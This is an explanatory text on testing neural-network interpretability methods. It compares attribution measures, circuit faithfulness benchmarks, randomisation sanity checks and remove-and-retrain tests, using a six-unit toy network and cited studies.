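Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with a more detailed gradient map to make a picture tied to the network's output. They found that untrained users could use it to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made the same predictions. Recognising the better network is useful, but easier than predicting what a network will do on a new image.

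### Writing down the question first

A designer who chooses the layer, the grouping and the cut after seeing the results can keep whichever picture looks most convincing. The six units' shares could illustrate an article about B or one about C and D, with no change to the scores. Writing a note of the question beforehand makes it harder to pick a picture this way. The note should state the five parts of the importance claim, how to group the units and where to cut. It also serves as a caption, so that a viewer doesn't mistake a large activation for a large effect.

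The objection is that researchers often don't know what to ask until they have looked. Ameisen and colleagues count exploration without a hypothesis among the main benefits of their graphs. This benefit is lost for inactive features, because a user can add one to the graph only after guessing that it matters.

The atlas provides the best example of a picture revealing something nobody would have thought to test for. Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark" and noticed a cell on the shark side that seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and to the red stitching on a baseball. When they added a baseball to a photo of a grey whale, the network classified the photo as a great white shark.

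But after noticing the pattern, they could use it to make a prediction and test it on other images. For each pair of classes they had compared, they tried ten sample pictures, including the original, on 1,000 images of the starting class. The added picture changed the label to the predicted class in about two out of five images, and in about half when they chose the best corner and size for it.

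## Testing whether the highlighted activations are the important ones

The baseball experiment was convincing because the picture suggested a prediction that could have failed. A ranking of activations is harder to check, because there is usually no independent record of which ones matter. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew what was important to a model wouldn't need to estimate it. Researchers therefore compare measures with one another, and which measure performs best can depend on which one they treat as the standard.

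For example, the table gives the correlation between four measures' scores for the six units and two possible standards: the drop in the cat score when each unit alone is set to zero, and the Shapley values with zero as the reference.

| Measure | Correlation with single removals | Correlation with Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 1 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 1 |
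| Activation size | 0.15 | 0 |
| Internal influence | −0.20 | −0.26 |

Gradient times activation perfectly matches the results of removing activations one at a time, because both assign zero importance to C and D. If Shapley values are the standard, integrated gradients comes first instead. Activation size and internal influence do far worse by both standards, so a test can identify a poor measure even if it can't establish how to rank two better ones.

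### Four measures on a hundred images

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three other measures of importance. On 100 ImageNet photographs, they removed high-scoring filters one at a time and recorded how far the top label's score fell. They ran a similar test on a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews.

The classifier test uses only the activations of a few selected filters and needs no removals. The table gives the correlations from the removal tests and the classifier's average accuracy over four sets of five labels.

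| Measure | Correlation, images | Correlation, reviews | Accuracy, 5 filters | Accuracy, 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation size | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |

Dhamdhere and colleagues say that the removal test artificially favours gradient times activation, because removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. The classifier test is also biased, because it favours filters that carry information about the class, such as unit A, whether or not the network uses that information. Conductance had the best average in this test, but with 15 filters and five kinds of water vessel, internal influence was slightly ahead, at 72.0% to 70.7%.

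In a third test, Dhamdhere and colleagues counted how many filters they had to remove to change the predicted label. When they removed filters in decreasing order of conductance, the label changed after an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters, and only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label on only five photographs. This is good evidence that high-conductance filters matter to the prediction. It doesn't show that conductance is better than gradient times activation, because the test compared conductance only with internal influence.

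### Groups of neurons that pass causal tests

Removing whole groups avoids some of the bias of single removals. Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores for choosing groups, using the same 852,263 prompts and the same thresholds for each. Removing a group had to change the predictions by a KL divergence of at least 0.7, and keeping it while removing most other MLP neurons in the same layers had to change them by no more than 0.2. Groups chosen by activation times gradient covered 9.94% of prompts, while groups chosen by activation size covered 2.72%.

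The gradient alone reached 6.31% coverage, so leaving out the gradient lowered coverage more than leaving out the activation. Multiplying activation size by the length of the outgoing weights hardly helped (2.74%), and standardising the activation lowered coverage slightly (2.53%). The choice of which quantity to take the gradient from mattered less. Coverage was 8.88% with the probability of the token that actually followed in the text, and 8.74% with the gap between the model's top two predictions.

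The shuffled groups, at 2.91%, did slightly better than every scoring method that didn't use gradients, including choosing neurons by size. But the shuffled groups reused neurons that activation times gradient had picked, so this comparison doesn't show whether choosing by size is better than choosing at random.

This comparison also has some of the bias that Dhamdhere and colleagues describe, because activation times gradient estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero, and the tests also set neurons to zero. As a further check that doesn't rely on their own removals, Shilov and colleagues compared their highest-scoring neurons with those that other researchers had found by a different method. The other researchers had identified 28 neurons for addition in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The 40 neurons in that layer with the highest scores on addition prompts included 17 of the 28, while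 40 picked at random from the layer's 14,336 would include 0.08 on average. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 neurons that the other researchers had found.

### Two methods that disagree

Two methods can both pass a test and still produce different pictures. Li and Subramani compared the scores that EAP-IG and RelP gave to attention heads and MLP blocks on the same examples, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36. This is consistent with the small overlap between the two methods' circuits (0.23 for heads and blocks, 0.16 for neurons). EAP-IG's circuits contained more units from early layers than RelP's, and in the two Gemma 2 models they consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks (93.5% and 98.5%).

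When two methods agree only weakly, a drawing made with one of them shouldn't be captioned "the circuit for addition", because that implies any sound method would have found the same units. Both methods could still be correct, since one circuit could contain C and the other D, and both would preserve the same 3 points with no units in common.

One response to disagreement between methods is to combine them. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, applied six measures to the last layer of a language model that classifies Alzheimer's disease, and trained a second network to produce a consensus explanation. They graded the explanations partly by sparseness and by stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Stability is useful in a clinic, but it isn't evidence of importance, because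 a method that highlighted unit A on every image would be perfectly stable.

### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

For circuits, the standard tests keep or remove the whole set. Faithfulness, which Arora and colleagues used to test their subject-verb agreement circuits, is the share of the target quantity m that remains with only the circuit in place. The matching score for removing the circuit is

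circuit completeness = (m with everything except the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0. The name "circuit completeness" is confusing because a low value is good, and because "completeness" also refers to a different property, that shares of credit add up to the output.

Here are the results for three possible circuits in the six-unit network, with the cat score as the target and zero as the substitute.

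| Circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit completeness |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, F | 1 | 0.3 |
| B, C, D, F | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D, F | 1 | 0 |

Testing faithfulness alone can't reveal that the first circuit leaves out D. Testing circuit completeness can, because D still supplies 3 of the 10 points after the circuit is removed. Neither test reveals that the third circuit includes A unnecessarily, because keeping or removing an idle unit has no effect. Researchers therefore also have to report the circuit's size and check whether a smaller one would work.

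The scores also depend on the value that replaces a unit's activation. A circuit of C and D has a faithfulness of 0.3 if the other units are set to zero, but 0.92 if they are set to their averages. F accounts for most of the difference, because setting it to its average preserves its 5 points.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits. One test set is private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the standings after a competition in which three teams entered eight such methods.

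The benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and summarises the results in two ways:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

CPR and CMD rank circuits differently because faithfulness can exceed 1. In the six-unit network, cat leads dog by 2 points on the cat image. If every unit except C and D is set to zero, cat leads by 3, because the circuit leaves out B, which favours dog. The faithfulness is then 1.5. CPR counts the extra 0.5 as a gain, while CMD counts it as an error. CPR is therefore better for finding the units that help a model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what works against the right answer.

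The table shows selected results for indirect object identification in two small models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connections between units instead of the units.

| Method | GPT-2: CMD | GPT-2: CPR | Qwen-2.5: CMD | Qwen-2.5: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG, input version | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG, activation version | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 |
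| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Connections with stable signs | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Arad and colleagues single out two entries. One, by Mondorf and colleagues, averaged the scores of four methods and got the strongest CPR results. The other, by Nikankin and colleagues, got especially strong CMD results by discarding connections whose effect was positive in some samples of the data and negative in others. Arad and colleagues suggest that this filtering brings the circuit closer to the whole model, but may also remove connections with strong but inconsistent effects.

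Neither method is best in every test. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the stable-sign method did worse than plain EAP, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09. The average of four methods has results only for the two smallest models. Arora and colleagues (2026) report that RelP is the best attribution method on the benchmark, but the competition's results don't include it. The leaderboard is still open to new entries.

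The benchmark replaces everything outside a circuit with values from a paired input, which favours methods that use the same replacement to compute their scores. On the GPT-2 task, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used paired inputs but 0.29 when it used means.

### Networks with a planted mechanism

The most direct way to know what truly matters in a network is to build it around a known mechanism. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know what each part does. InterpBench provides small transformers trained to follow a chosen circuit, so their weights are more like those of ordinary models. Boglioni and colleagues applied the same idea to stored facts by confining personal details to known weights.

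Arad and colleagues report InterpBench scores for several methods, where higher is better. The activation version of EAP-IG did best, at 0.81, followed by EAP with means at 0.78 and EAP with paired inputs at 0.73. Random scores got 0.44. The two EAP variants ranked in the opposite order on the GPT-2 task. One possible reason is that the planted circuit in InterpBench doesn't depend on anyone's choice of replacement value, but the networks also differ in other ways.

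Testing a method on a planted mechanism, where the answer is known, can reveal that the method fails. Success is weaker evidence, because a designed network may be simpler than one that learned its task from ordinary data. For example, it may have fewer backup components and fewer components that counteract others, both of which make large language models hard to analyse.

### Random controls

Removing any large set of units will damage a network, so a drop in accuracy means little without a comparison. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of the same size, drawn from outside the circuit and containing the same number of each kind of unit. They then calculate

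necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Suppose an intact model is right 90% of the time, 81% without the random set, and 36% without the circuit. The circuit's necessity is then (81 − 36)/90 = 0.5. The random set needs to contain the same kinds of unit as the circuit because an MLP block contains far more of the model than an attention head does. Almost any circuit made mostly of blocks would look necessary when compared with a random set made mostly of heads.

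Most of the circuits passed this test. The clearest exception was the circuit for a Boolean logic task, where removing it did little more harm than removing the random set. The same heads and blocks recurred in this circuit from example to example, so a picture of them would have looked like a consistent finding.

### Randomised weights and labels

A different kind of check tests whether a method depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back, and compared the new maps with the originals. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

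Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when layers were given random weights. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods, also failed, although it had helped Selvaraju and colleagues' users recognise the stronger of two networks. A map can therefore help people with one task and still be a poor guide to what a network has learned.

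For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the network's last layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the new map. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so shapes from the photograph appear in the map even when the gradients are meaningless. A person checking by eye could easily have accepted the map as correct.

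*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in response that the outcome of the check depends on the images. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the relevant object in the trained network and its map differed visibly from the one for a random network. When a photograph has only one prominent object, maps from trained and untrained networks may both highlight it. Failing the check on such photographs is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the method's maps are always independent of the network.

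The same test is easy to apply to hidden units. Randomising only the weights *after* a layer leaves that layer's activations unchanged, so a ranking by size or selectivity can't change either, even though the network's answers are now nonsense. In the six-unit example, A would still come first with an activation of 10, whatever happened to the weights in the cat score.

### Retraining after removal

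A weakness of deleting the most important pixels and measuring the drop in accuracy is that the network was never trained on such damaged photographs. Hooker and colleagues address this with remove and retrain (ROAR). They replace the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

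With 90% of the pixels removed at random from ImageNet photographs, the original ResNet-50 was right only 0.5% of the time. A retrained one was right 63.53% of the time, compared with 76.68% on intact photographs. Most of the accuracy lost in the ordinary deletion test was therefore due to the images being unfamiliar, not to the loss of information.

By this test, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad, which averages estimates over noisy copies of the input, did worse than a single estimate, although it produces cleaner maps. Squaring each estimate before averaging, or taking the variance of the estimates, did far better than random.

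However, the scores describe the original network, not the retrained one. With the six units, ROAR would remove C and D and retrain the rest of the network. Training could then put a weight on A, which is just as good a sign of a cat, and the accuracy would not fall. C and D would look unimportant, although the original network relied on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until a whole set of redundant inputs is gone, so they test several levels of removal.

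Later results raise a further doubt about removing pixels and retraining, which seems to favour smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing 70% of the pixels in order of integrated gradients left accuracy on CIFAR-10 unchanged after retraining, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM's smooth maps may have given it an advantage. The paper's own method performed about as well as Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps. This would make sense if neighbouring pixels carry similar information, because scattered pixels can be replaced by their neighbours, while removing a smooth patch removes the neighbours too.

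*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that integrated gradients does badly on ROAR even though it satisfies completeness, and argues that methods should therefore be tested instead of relying on axioms. Testing is sensible, but ROAR is biased towards blurry maps, so the bad result doesn't show that the shares integrated gradients assigns are wrong.

### Claims that could turn out false

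All these tests need a claim precise enough to fail. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* illustrates this with four versions of a claim about selective neurons:

1. Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
2. If selectivity is important, a network should contain selective neurons. This could be false, but finding such neurons wouldn't show that they do anything.
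3. If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy. This predicts the result of an intervention.
4. Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on directions that span many neurons, removing a curve direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

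The last version is the strongest because it includes a rival explanation and a result that would favour it. The paper also recommends making numerical comparisons with a baseline, such as an edge detector, and being more suspicious of a picture the more intuitive it feels. A striking picture can give a strong sense of understanding even when it is inaccurate.

The caption "C and D are the heart of the cat detector" can't be tested as written. A testable caption would be "Replacing both C and D with their values on the dog image lowers cat's lead by 3 points, replacing A changes nothing, and no other pair has as large an effect." This caption would be wrong if the lead fell by only 1 point, or if replacing B and F lowered it by 4.
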